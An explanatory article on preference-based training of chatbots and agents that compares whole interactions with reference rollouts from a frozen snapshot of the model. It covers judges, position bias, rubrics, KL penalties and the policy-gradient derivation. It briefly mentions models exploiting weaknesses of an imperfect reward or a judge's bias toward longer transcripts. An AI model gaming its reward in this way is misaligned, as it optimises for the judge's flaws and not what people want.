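# Training generative models on preferences between whole interactions, compared with reference rollouts from the model itself

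## What does it mean to train a model on preferences between whole interactions?

Developers usually finish training a generative model, such as a chatbot or a tool-using agent, with feedback on what the model produces. In one family of methods, that feedback consists of comparisons between complete interactions. The model runs a conversation or a task to the end several times from the same starting point. A judge, sometimes a person but more often another model, picks the better of two transcripts, and training makes the behaviour in the winning transcripts more likely. The judge does not score transcripts individually, and it usually compares the model's transcripts with ones from a frozen copy of the model being trained. The family has no settled name: researchers have published versions as self-play preference optimization, Nash learning and multi-turn preference optimization, and others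 train on pairwise win rates within a group of samples.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) built an environment in which one language model plays a teacher and another plays a student. Both sample conversations in the paper open with the teacher announcing a lesson on the periodic table, and in both the student learns best through discussion. In the first, the student asks for a class discussion. The teacher refuses, calls discussions a waste of time and blames the student for not following, and the student ends the conversation. In the second, the teacher plans an explanation and a quiz, the student says that sounds boring, and the teacher agrees to try a discussion. By the end, the student has asked about protons and thanks the teacher for the explanation. The judge's prompt contains both full transcripts, a short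 description of good teaching, and a request to output 1 or 2.

The second teacher also wants to lecture at first, and gives way only on its fourth turn. A judge who read only the first three turns of each conversation would have had much less evidence for comparing them. Lang and colleagues illustrate the general point with a chatbot that lacks the information it needs to answer well. Asking the user for details may be better than answering at once, but a rater cannot tell until the user has replied and the chatbot has used the reply. Similarly, a car dealer's high opening price can look like a mistake but be part of a good strategy.

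The same idea applies to agents that use software tools. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with a judge that compares two complete runs at the same task, including tool calls, and picks the safer and more appropriate one. Because the judge sees the whole run, it can penalize an unsafe step in the middle even when the final answer looks fine.

### Policies, rollouts and snapshots

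A policy, written π, is the generative model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next output, given everything that has happened so far. An interaction is everything that happens from one starting input to the end, including the model's outputs, the user's replies and any tool results. A rollout, written τ, is one interaction sampled by running a policy from a given input. A second run from the same input will usually produce a different rollout, because the model draws its outputs at random. A snapshot, written π_k, is a frozen copy of the model's parameters at round k of training, used to generate rollouts.

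Let x be the starting input, y₁, y₂ and so on the model's outputs, and u₁, u₂ and so on whatever comes back from the user or the tools. The probability of a whole interaction is then a product:

p(τ | x) = π(y₁ | x) · q(u₁ | x, y₁) · π(y₂ | x, y₁, u₁) · q(u₂ | x, y₁, u₁, y₂) · …

Here q stands for the environment, meaning the user and the tools. A language model generates an output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so each π factor is itself the product of the probabilities of the output's tokens.

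Suppose the model opens with a message that had probability 0.2, the user gives a reply that had probability 0.5, and the model closes with a message that had probability 0.1. The probability of the whole interaction was 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. If training triples the probability of the closing message, the probability of the interaction rises to 0.03. The user's 0.5 stays the same because training changes the π factors but not the q factors. Training can still affect which replies the model receives, but only by changing what the model writes. For example, a teacher that invites questions will get more of them. Agarwal and colleagues apply this by masking the text that tools return, so that the update applies only to text the model wrote.

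### From a score to an update

Suppose for the moment that each rollout comes with some number that says how well it went. The policy gradient is the standard way to turn such numbers into a change of parameters. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it by taking the logarithm of the product above. The product becomes a sum, the environment's terms do not depend on the model's parameters, and so they drop out of the gradient. What remains is

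∇J = E[ A(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ) ]

where J is the expected score, hₜ is everything that came before output t, and E is an average over rollouts from the policy. A(τ) is the advantage: how much better the rollout did than expected for its input. In words, the update raises the log-probability of the outputs in rollouts that scored above expectation and lowers it for those that scored below. If rollouts from a given opening score 0.5 on average, one that scores 0.8 has an advantage of +0.3 and becomes more likely, while one that scores 0.2 has an advantage of −0.3 and becomes less likely. Subtracting the expected score leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and makes it less noisy.

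Training on a score alone can carry a model a long way from where it began. The usual brake is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trainer picks a fixed earlier model, the anchor policy μ, and subtracts from the objective a cost

β · KL(π ‖ μ), where KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / μ(y) )

and the sum runs over the possible outputs y. Take a case with only two possible replies. The anchor policy gives each of them 0.5, and training has moved the model to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Let the first reply score 1 and the second 0, and set β to 0.5. The move from 0.5 to 0.9 has then gained 0.4 in expected score at a cost of about 0.18. Going on to 0.99 would gain another 0.09 and cost another 0.13, so the penalised objective favours stopping short.

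Extending the penalty to whole interactions requires no new methods. Lang and colleagues prove that the divergence between two policies' distributions over complete conversations equals the expected sum of their divergences at each turn, because both policies face the same environment.

The penalty is meant to keep the model from drifting off and exploiting the weaknesses of an imperfect reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to Lambert, most implementations of training from human feedback still use the penalty in 2026, though many teams that train reasoning on checkable answers have switched it off.

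### Standard training from human feedback

In most systems trained on human preferences, the score comes from a reward model, and the reward model rests on an assumption about how comparisons come about. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each output has a hidden score r and that the chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

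If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, A wins about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. The assumption also implies win rates for pairs that nobody has compared. If a third output, C, has a score of 0, then B beats C about 73% of the time and A must beat C about 88% of the time, even if judges would actually choose A more or less often than that.

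Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in the second of three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model whose scores best explain those judgments under Bradley-Terry. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model gives each one a pointwise reward, which is a score assigned without reference to any other answer, and a policy-gradient method raises the expected score under a KL penalty. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the template, used roughly 10,000 examples in the first stage, comparisons on 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 prompts in the third, according to Lambert. An episode in this recipe normally consists of one prompt and one answer, so no user replies partway through.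 The comparisons are used to fit the reward model, and the pointwise reward is then used to train the language model.

Researchers trained programs on people's comparisons of behaviour before they applied the method to chatbots. Early work by Akrour and others asked for preferences between whole trajectories. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. The clips in a pair generally began from different situations. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward function to people's choices, then trained the program to maximise that reward. Their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could judge directly. With a fitted reward function, people had to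 give feedback on less than 1% of it.

A judge that is itself a model can compare rollouts throughout training, which makes fitting a reward function optional. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gave an early, clear description of how to train without a fitted reward. The method samples several trajectories from the policy, has a preference model compare them, and uses each trajectory's proportion of wins as its reward. The paper's experiments were on simulated control tasks. The same year, Lang and colleagues applied comparisons of complete rollouts to multi-turn dialogue. Developers may still train the judge in advance on a fixed set of preferences, as Lang and colleagues did, but it keeps comparing new pairs throughout training.

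### Two meanings of "reference"

The word "reference" often causes confusion in this literature. Many papers use "reference policy" for the anchor policy, the fixed model in the KL penalty. The trainer computes how likely the anchor policy would have been to write text that the current model wrote. If the current model gave an output probability 0.02 and the anchor policy gave it 0.01, the log-ratio is ln 2, or about 0.69. Averaging these log-ratios over many of the current model's samples estimates the KL divergence. The anchor policy doesn't need to generate any text for this, and no judge evaluates it.

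A reference rollout is a complete interaction that starts from the same input as the rollout being evaluated and is compared with it. The judge reads both as text, so its verdict doesn't depend on the probability any model assigned to the words. The comparisons require reference rollouts but not the anchor policy, which limits how far training moves the model.

Both meanings of "reference" can appear in the same paper. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models on creative writing, describes standard training with a KL term towards a "reference model", which is the initial model. Its own algorithm then picks one response at random from the current group as a "temporary reference" for judging the others. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls this sampled response a "dynamic anchor", although it has nothing to do with a KL penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026)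 uses "reference policy" in a different sense, for a snapshot of the parameters that collected the current batch of data, held fixed during the update. When reading a new paper, it is safest to check whether its "reference" supplies probabilities or transcripts.

The anchor policy and the first snapshot are often the same model. Later snapshots differ from the anchor policy, because each round takes a new snapshot of the updated model while the anchor policy stays fixed.

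### The training loop

Published versions differ in detail, but most of them fit one loop:

1. Take a snapshot. Copy the model's current parameters and freeze the copy as π_k.
2. Sample rollouts. Run the model from each starting input to the end of the interaction. At this point the model and its snapshot are identical.
3. Sample reference rollouts. Run the snapshot from the same inputs, with fresh randomness.
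4. Compare. Give the judge pairs of complete transcripts that share an input, and average the verdicts for each rollout into a win rate.
5. Update. Raise the log-probability of the model's outputs in rollouts that won more than expected, lower it in those that won less, apply the KL penalty if there is one, and return to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 often merge. Lang and colleagues draw two conversations per opening from the current policy and compare them. Agarwal and colleagues draw four runs per task and have the judge compare every pair, which takes six calls, so each run serves as a reference rollout for the other three. A run that beats two of the others and ties with the third scores 2.5 out of 3 points, a win rate of 0.83. Each comparison splits one point between two runs, so the average win rate across the four is always 0.5. This run's advantage is its win rate minus that average, or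 0.33.

Because of that fixed average, the win rate against the model's own snapshot can't be used to measure progress. It averages one half in every round, however much the model has improved, because the snapshot has improved too. Measuring progress requires a fixed opponent, and Lang and colleagues used a teacher model that had only had supervised training. Across 1,000 conversations judged by Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, their best variant at the larger of two model sizes had an average preference of 0.96 over that baseline. Gemini Ultra had also supplied the training preferences, so the figure shows that the method moved the teacher towards what this judge favours. The student was also a language model, so whether human pupils would learn more from the teacher is untested.

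## How is a preference between two interactions measured?

A win rate is an average of values from a preference measure, a function P(τ, τ') that takes two rollouts from the same starting input and returns a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the judge prefers τ, 0 means it prefers τ', and 1/2 means a tie.

Lang and colleagues treat the values in between as probabilities, so P(τ, τ') is the chance that the judge picks τ. The trainer observes only the judge's verdicts, not this probability, and each verdict is like one toss of a weighted coin. If P is 0.7, the fraction of 25 verdicts that favor τ will typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.09.

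A value near 1/2 can mean either that raters see little difference between the rollouts, or that half of them firmly prefer one and half firmly prefer the other. Swamy and colleagues draw attention to the second case, because a model that settles on either option leaves half of the raters dissatisfied.

The same function also compares policies. Averaging the win rates of many rollouts from the current model gives that model's win rate against the snapshot that produced the reference rollouts.

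### Scales and requirements

Swamy and colleagues put preferences on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is a tie. The conversion is

S(τ, τ') = 2 · P(τ, τ') − 1, and back again P(τ, τ') = (S(τ, τ') + 1) / 2

so a preference of 0.8 becomes 0.6, and 0.5 becomes 0. The choice of scale does not affect which rollout wins, but it does affect the other settings. Every difference between two rollouts is twice as large on the wider scale, so a KL penalty with β = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale restrains the model as much as one with β = 0.2 on the other. Readers who compare penalty strengths across papers need to check the scale first.

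Both rollouts must start from the same input. A tutoring session with a cooperative student usually ends better than one with a bored student, so comparing the two would partly measure the student. After that, the user's replies can differ, since they depend on what the model wrote.

The measure must also be antisymmetric, which means that swapping the two rollouts swaps the verdict:

P(τ, τ') + P(τ', τ) = 1

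The probabilities P(τ, τ') and P(τ', τ) sum to 1, so if τ beats τ' with probability 0.7, then τ' beats τ with probability 0.3. On the wider scale, the condition becomes S(τ, τ') = −S(τ', τ). Lang and colleagues call this property symmetry, and Swamy and colleagues call it anti-symmetry. A rollout compared with an exact copy of itself must get 1/2, because 2 · P(τ, τ) = 1.

Because of antisymmetry, each comparison splits exactly one point between two runs, and the average win rate within a group is always one half. Preferences over three or more rollouts can satisfy these requirements without forming a ranking. For example, a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This possibility affects the outcome of training.

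### Human raters

People usually choose between two outputs, and sometimes also rate how strongly they prefer one. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so it doesn't allow ties. Developers often discard the strength of the preference before fitting a reward model, as Anthropic did when it reduced the eight points to a win or loss.

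Human labels are expensive and slow to arrive. According to Lambert, a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and might deliver in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers often discard much of the early batches because of quality problems, and they have to book work on mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

Whole interactions take longer to judge than single answers. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected votes from a public site where people ask two unnamed models to build a website and then choose the version they prefer. Excluding votes cast in under one minute or after more than ten, voters spent an average of 230 seconds with the websites. One of the paper's training runs generated 3,072 websites in each of 35 batches, about 107,500 in all. At that pace, one human comparison per website would take nearly 6,900 hours.

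This cost has shaped the data that exist. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges, or of conversations that are identical until the last turn. Lambert likewise reports that raters normally give a preference only on the final prompt. When they give one at every turn, the conversation continues from the answer they chose, so there is no complete rejected conversation to compare with the chosen one.

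### A model trained on pairs

A developer can instead collect a fixed set of comparisons once and train a model to predict them. The trained model outputs a probability. For each pair in the data, training minimises

loss = −log P(winner, loser)

The loss is 0.11 if the model assigned the winner a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it assigned 0.5, and 2.30 if it assigned 0.1. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, which pushes the model towards probabilities that match how often raters choose each side.

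Some of these models read both transcripts together and output P directly. Others are Bradley-Terry reward models, which are automatically antisymmetric because swapping the transcripts only changes the sign of the score difference. However, Bradley-Terry models cannot represent cyclic preferences.

Most of the effort in using a reward model comes at the start. Chi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on 20,160 human comparisons, and some open reward models have used millions of pairs. After that, each judgment takes one or two passes through a model of moderate size. But the training pairs become less useful as the policy changes, because its outputs move away from the examples the reward model learned from. Lambert also reports that preference data work best when they come from the same family of models as the one being trained, because each family has its own writing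 style.

Li and colleagues tried to fill the gap in conversation data without human raters. They simulated pairs of conversations from the same opening, and in one of each pair a hidden instruction made the assistant give a worse reply at every turn. This produced 31,000 pairs that differ over several turns, which they added to about 73,000 ordinary pairs. They then used reward models to pick among two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. The reward model trained on the combined set produced conversations that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, generally preferred. Gemini 1.5 Pro had also simulated both speakers in the added pairs, so part of the gain may be agreement with that model's preferences.

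### A prompted language model

The most flexible judge is a general language model that receives both transcripts and written criteria. Developers can change what it rewards by editing the criteria, without new labels or retraining. It usually outputs a choice, such as the 1 or 2 in the teaching experiment, and some prompts also allow a tie. If developers can read the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2", they can use them as a graded preference instead.

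Each verdict costs little compared with a human one, but training needs a great many. In *Open Rubric System*, Alibaba reserved 128 GPUs for the judge while training a 235-billion-parameter model. Judging took 45% of each training step's time, compared with 33% for generating the rollouts and 13% for updating the model.

In its summary of Lambert's chapter on synthetic data, his publisher, Manning, gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while labels from AI models have low noise and high bias. Noise averages out over many comparisons. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs and its mistakes are random. A rollout that people prefer to 80% of its references will then have an expected win rate of 0.62. This is closer to 0.5 than the true rate, but still above it, and more comparisons make the preference clearer. If the same judge errs mainly by favouring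 longer transcripts, more comparisons will repeat the error, and the trained model can learn to exploit it.

The low-bias half of the rule needs some care, since human raters also have systematic biases. According to Lambert, they favor flattery, length and certain formatting, and they tend to judge an answer by its opening. Lambert finds mixed evidence on whether AI labels can replace human ones. Academic studies report comparable results, but leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

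### When the order of presentation changes the verdict

A judge that reads two transcripts has to read one of them first, and many models favour a position. This breaks antisymmetry. Let f(a, b) be the judge's preference for a when a comes first. Suppose that τ deserves 0.6 against τ', and that the judge adds 0.15 to whichever transcript it reads first. Then

f(τ, τ') = 0.75 and f(τ', τ) = 0.55

The two numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.30. Each transcript wins when it comes first.

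The repair is to run the judge in both orders and average the two preferences for the same transcript:

P(τ, τ') = ½ · [ f(τ, τ') + 1 − f(τ', τ) ]

In the example, this gives ½ · (0.75 + 0.45) = 0.60 for τ and ½ · (0.55 + 0.25) = 0.40 for τ', which again sum to 1. This holds for any judge, because f(τ, τ') and f(τ', τ) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel when the two averages are added. Two identical transcripts each get exactly 1/2.

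Averaging over both orders restores antisymmetry, but it can't add information the judge lacks. It recovered the true 0.6 here because the bonus for coming first was the same in both orders. If a judge always picks the first transcript, averaging gives 1/2 for every pair, which satisfies antisymmetry but doesn't show which transcript is better.

If uncorrected, the bias can affect training. Suppose there are four equally good runs of the same task, and the judge compares each pair once, always reading the lower-numbered run first. With the same bonus of 0.15, run 1 comes first in all three of its comparisons and gets a win rate of 0.65, while run 4 never comes first and gets 0.35. The update would then make run 1's behaviour more likely and run 4's less likely, only because of their numbering. Judging both orders removes the effect but takes twelve calls instead of six. Choosing the order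 at random for each pair needs no extra calls and removes the bias on average, but it leaves more noise in any one group.

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on pairs of edited images from the MMRB2 benchmark, showing each pair in both orders and counting how often a model changed which image it preferred. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, changed its choice on 54.7% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. The older Qwen3-VL-8B changed its choice on 44.1%, and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 25.5%.

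The 54.7% figure comes from a task this model could hardly do, since its average accuracy on these pairs was 51.4% and guessing gives 50%. Results on images are also weak evidence of how often the same model would flip on conversations. The problem would not have been visible from accuracy alone, because the model scored 51.3% in one order and 51.5% in the other.

The other two models were more accurate on pairs where their verdict stayed the same in both orders. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had overall accuracies of 62.0% and 65.8%, but both reached about 71% on these pairs. This figure can be worked out because a pair on which the verdict flips always contributes one right answer and one wrong one. The smaller model was about as reliable as the larger one when its verdict held in both orders, but its verdict held less often.

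*Open Rubric System* uses such a check instead of averaging. Its judge compares each pair in both orders, and the system records "Same" if the two verdicts contradict each other. With plain win-or-loss verdicts, this gives the same result as averaging, because one win and one loss average to 1/2. With graded verdicts, the check is stricter. In the example above, each transcript won when it came first, so the check would record a tie, while averaging would keep the slight preference of 0.6.

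Ties of this kind are common when a model's rollouts are compared with each other. On four standard benchmarks, the system's main judge labelled between 6% and 20% of pairs "Same". During training, that share rose from about 30% to 45% by step 70, then levelled off. According to the developers, this is because answers sampled from one policy resemble each other more than benchmark pairs do. Comparisons with reference rollouts from the model's own snapshot are therefore harder for the judge than its benchmark scores suggest. The developers drop a prompt from the update when too many of its pairs are ties.

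### Combining several criteria

An interaction can be better in one respect and worse in another, and the update needs one number. A judge can weigh everything up silently and output a winner, but then nobody can see which consideration decided the matter. *Open Rubric System* has the judge work through the comparison in steps. It first lists the important differences between the two responses. From these differences and a general written guideline, it draws up criteria for this particular pair and gives each a weight. It then compares the responses on each criterion with a verdict from −2 (clearly worse) to 2 (clearly better). A calculation outside the model takes the weighted average:

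s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and vₖ is its verdict.

The system's published tests cover responses rather than long interactions, and its developers leave conversations and tool use to future work. The arithmetic carries over without change, however. Suppose a judge compared two tutoring sessions as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict for the first session | Weight × verdict |
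|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to how the student learns | 5 | +2 | +10 |
| Explains the subject correctly | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps explanations short | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The weights add up to 10 and the products to 8, so s is 0.8 on a scale from −2 to 2. Dividing by 2 gives 0.4 on the −1-to-1 scale, which the usual conversion turns into a preference of 0.7.

The tied criterion's verdict is 0, but its weight still counts in the denominator. Without it, s would be 8/7, or 1.14, and the preference would be 0.79. Criteria on which both sessions do equally well therefore pull the result towards a tie, which is one reason to start from the differences. In the developers' tests, the full procedure picked the right response on 90.7% of the items in RewardBench v2, a benchmark for reward models. Skipping the explicit list of differences lowered this to 88.9%, and writing the criteria from the user's request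 alone lowered it to 86.2%.

The general guideline mattered even more. With the original hand-written version and the same prompt, accuracy was 85.4%. The developers improved the guideline with an automated search that edited it and kept the versions that agreed best with human labels on about 2,000 pairs. Human preferences therefore still enter the system, but through a text that developers can read and correct.

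A weighted average is antisymmetric if swapping the responses reverses every verdict and leaves the criteria and weights unchanged. A judge that writes new criteria on each call may not meet this condition, so both orders still need to be judged when rubrics are used. Rubrics also don't rule out a hidden overall preference. The developers acknowledge that a model that sees both responses may favour one before it chooses its criteria.

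Some requirements can be checked without comparing responses. For example, if the user asked for at most 200 words, a program can count them. *Open Rubric System* adds a bonus for each such requirement that a response meets and subtracts the same amount for each one it misses. The total is then not purely a measure of preference, because part of it doesn't depend on what the response is compared with.

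### Why the judge needs the whole interaction

The value of a clarifying question depends on what follows it. Suppose a user asks a support assistant how to reset a router that turns out to have no reset button. In one rollout, the assistant immediately gives general instructions and has to start again. In another, it asks which model the user owns, looks up the right procedure and solves the problem. A judge that sees both full transcripts might give the second rollout a preference score of 0.9.

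In a third rollout, the model asks the same question but ignores the reply and gives the general instructions. The user has wasted a turn, and the judge might put this rollout at only 0.2 against the direct answer. The second and third rollouts are identical through the first turn, so a judge that stops there has to give them the same value. It can at best estimate the average over what might follow. If the model makes good use of the reply half the time, that average is 0.55.

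The average also changes during training. As the model gets better at using replies, asking a question becomes a better choice, so a label someone gave to the question alone goes out of date. Lang and colleagues therefore define preferences only between the final states of two interactions. In a dialogue, the final state contains the entire conversation. In their description of tool use, it contains a summary of the results so far, and anything the summary leaves out cannot affect the preference.

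Tests on software provide some evidence that judges do better when they see more of what happened. A game's code and first screen may look fine even though the player falls through the floor. Chi and colleagues had an AI agent operate each application with mouse and keyboard, and gave the recording to a judge. In one experiment, they used 3,327 pairs of games that people had voted on, and trained separate reward models on increasingly long portions of each recording, without the source code. The models matched the human vote on 64.37% of pairs when given only the first frame, 67.84% with four frames, and 69.29% with all 26.

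About 70% of the improvement came within the first four frames, which cover less than a second of a recording of about five seconds. With a single screenshot, agreement stayed at about 65% at every resolution the researchers tried, which suggests that the judge needed to see how the game behaved rather than a sharper picture. The experiment is only indirect evidence about conversations, because the recordings show an agent trying out a finished product rather than the interaction that produced it.

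The benefit of the recording also depended on the judge and on the recording's quality. Across all 6,858 pairs of websites and games, Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human votes 65.6% of the time when it read only the code and 69.1% when it also had the recording. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna showed no significant gain. When Chi and colleagues kept the trained reward models fixed but replaced the recordings with ones made by a weaker agent, agreement with human votes on the game pairs fell by about three percentage points.

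## How does a comparison become an update to the model?

The preference measure gives a number for a pair of transcripts. To update the model's parameters from these numbers, developers define an objective, a single quantity that training is meant to increase. They then compute its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the objective fastest. In this family of methods, the objective is the model's win rate against its own snapshot, minus a KL penalty.

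### The objective, one term at a time

Suppose the support assistant from the router example has only two options: ask which router the user owns and then solve the problem, or give general instructions at once. The judge gives the transcript with the question a preference of 0.9 over the one with general instructions.

A single comparison gives P(τ, τ'). Averaging it over reference rollouts from the snapshot gives the win rate of one rollout:

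w_k(τ) = E[ P(τ, τ') ], with τ' drawn from π_k

If the snapshot asks the question half the time, a rollout that asks ties with half the references and beats the other half with probability 0.9, so its win rate is ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.7. A rollout that answers directly has a win rate of ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.3.

The next step is to average w_k(τ) over rollouts from the model in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its parameters, and over the starting inputs x. This gives the model's overall win rate against the snapshot. Subtracting the penalty for drifting from the anchor policy μ completes the objective:

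J_k(θ) = E[ P(τ, τ') ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ μ), with τ drawn from π_θ and τ' from π_k

If the current model asks with probability p and the snapshot with probability q, the win rate is 0.5 + 0.4 · (p − q). Without a penalty, the objective is highest at p = 1, so the model would always ask. If the anchor policy asks half the time, the objective is highest at p = 0.69 when β is 0.5 and at p = 0.98 when β is 0.1.

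*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same objective to train models on single responses. Its version adds a term for the opponent's KL divergence from the anchor policy, to keep the two sides of the comparison symmetric. The opponent is fixed during an update, so this term is constant and doesn't change the gradient.

### From the objective to its gradient

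As long as the snapshot is fixed, w_k(τ) doesn't depend on θ. Only the probability of sampling each rollout does. Writing p_θ(τ | x) for that probability, the gradient of the win rate for one input is

∇ Σ p_θ(τ | x) · w_k(τ) = Σ w_k(τ) · ∇p_θ(τ | x) = E[ w_k(τ) · ∇ log p_θ(τ | x) ]

where the sums run over all possible rollouts. The last step uses the identity ∇p = p · ∇ log p, which turns the sum into an average over rollouts that the model can sample. The gradient of log p_θ(τ | x) is the sum of the gradients for the model's own outputs, because the user's and the tools' terms drop out. The result is the ordinary policy gradient with the win rate against the snapshot in place of a reward.

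The KL penalty adjusts each rollout's score:

∇J_k = E[ ( w_k(τ) − β · log( π_θ(τ) / μ(τ) ) ) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(yₜ | hₜ) ]

Here π_θ(τ) and μ(τ) are the probabilities that the two policies give to all the model's outputs in τ. A rollout's score is reduced if the model is now more likely than the anchor policy to write it. In the router example with β = 0.5, suppose the model and its snapshot have both reached p = 0.69. Asking then has a win rate of 0.62 and a penalty of 0.16. Answering directly has a win rate of 0.22 but gains 0.24 because the model has become less likely to do it. Both adjusted scores are 0.46, so the expected update is zero.

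This derivation doesn't require a gradient from the judge. It uses the verdict only as a number, so the judge can be a person, a commercial model accessed through an API or a fixed set of rules. Munos and colleagues point out that a person's choice, coded as 1 or 0, can replace the probability P(τ, τ') in the formula. The choices average to P(τ, τ'), so the expected gradient is the same, although each update is noisier.

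### Subtracting one half

Every win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the formula as it stands never gives a rollout a negative score. Even a rollout that loses most of its comparisons gets a positive score, and the update raises its log-probability, though by less than it raises a better rollout's. These updates are noisy, but they still work when averaged over enough samples, because probabilities must sum to 1 and raising the better rollouts more lowers the probability of the worse ones.

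The usual remedy is to subtract a constant. For any constant c,

E[ c · ∇ log p_θ(τ | x) ] = c · Σ ∇p_θ(τ | x) = c · ∇1 = 0

since the probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1 whatever θ is. Subtracting c therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Munos and colleagues choose ½, which is the preference for any rollout over an identical one. When the model equals its snapshot, ½ is also exactly the average win rate, so the scores are centred on zero and the advantage of a rollout is

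A(τ) = w_k(τ) − ½

Methods that score each rollout on its own have to estimate the average score. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, runs the model several times on the same prompt and uses the group's mean score as the baseline. If four attempts at a mathematics question score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, and the two correct attempts get positive advantages. When rollouts are compared instead, the average doesn't have to be estimated, because it is known in advance from antisymmetry.

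GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so four rollouts with win rates of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 get the same advantages as four with 0.70, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.30. An input whose rollouts have nearly equal win rates then counts as much as one with a clear winner, and the update no longer follows the gradient of J_k exactly.

Shani, Lang and colleagues, who trained the teacher model, subtract a more detailed baseline that can differ from one turn to the next. To compute it, they train a second model to predict the final preference from the conversation so far.

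### An example with four reference rollouts

Suppose the model produces two rollouts, A and B, from the same input, and the snapshot produces four reference rollouts. The judge compares A and B with each reference:

| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 | Reference 4 | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Rollout B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

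The update raises the log-probability of everything the model wrote in A and lowers it for B, although the judge never compares A with B directly. A is raised despite losing to reference 4 because only its average score counts. If the trainer had used reference 4 alone, both rollouts would have scored 0.4 and the update would have pushed both down by the same amount. Using more references makes this less likely but requires more calls to the judge.

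Suppose A and B are two of ten equally likely rollouts, and the model has one adjustable number, a logit, for each rollout. A softmax function turns the ten logits into probabilities. One gradient step with a step size of 1, averaged over the two samples, adds 0.075 to A's logit and subtracts 0.075 from B's. A's probability rises from 10% to 10.8%, B's falls to 9.3%, and the other eight barely change.

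Without the subtraction, the same two samples would have given scores of 0.65 and 0.35. The step would have raised A to 13.1% and B to 11.3%, and lowered the probabilities of the eight rollouts that weren't sampled. B would have become more likely even though it lost to the references on average. These errors cancel over many batches, but a training run has a limited number of steps.

A real model uses the same parameters for all of its outputs instead of storing a separate number for each rollout, so raising the probability of A also raises the probability of similar conversations. Training on a few rollouts can therefore change the model's behaviour on inputs it hasn't seen.

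### Why the snapshot must stay fixed

The snapshot and the model are identical at the start of a round, but treating them as one policy and differentiating the win rate with respect to both sides would remove the training signal.

Let F(θ, φ) be the win rate of a policy with parameters θ against one with parameters φ. Antisymmetry requires F(θ, φ) + F(φ, θ) = 1, so F(θ, θ) = ½ for every θ, and the gradient of F(θ, θ) with respect to θ is zero. In the router example, the win rate is 0.5 + 0.4 · (p − q). Raising p by 0.1 raises the win rate by 0.04 if q is fixed, but leaves it unchanged if q rises by the same amount.

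The preference term's gradient is zero because two effects cancel. Changing θ for the sampled rollout improves the model's play, but changing it for the reference improves the opponent by the same amount. If the optimizer could adjust both, making the references worse would raise the objective as much as making the rollouts better. With a KL penalty in the objective, only the penalty would have a gradient, so training would pull the model back towards the anchor policy.

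Munos and colleagues therefore put a stop-gradient on the opponent, which means training treats it as a constant even when it has the same parameters as the model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) defines self-play in the same way, as gradient ascent on the payoff against another player that uses the same policy. Storing the reference rollouts as text and the verdicts as numbers has the same effect as a stop-gradient.

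A reference rollout may still receive an update of its own, provided it gets its own score. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse an update that draws two responses from the current policy and uses one verdict for both. Leaving out the KL terms, it is

( v − ½ ) · ( ∇ log π_θ(τ) − ∇ log π_θ(τ') )

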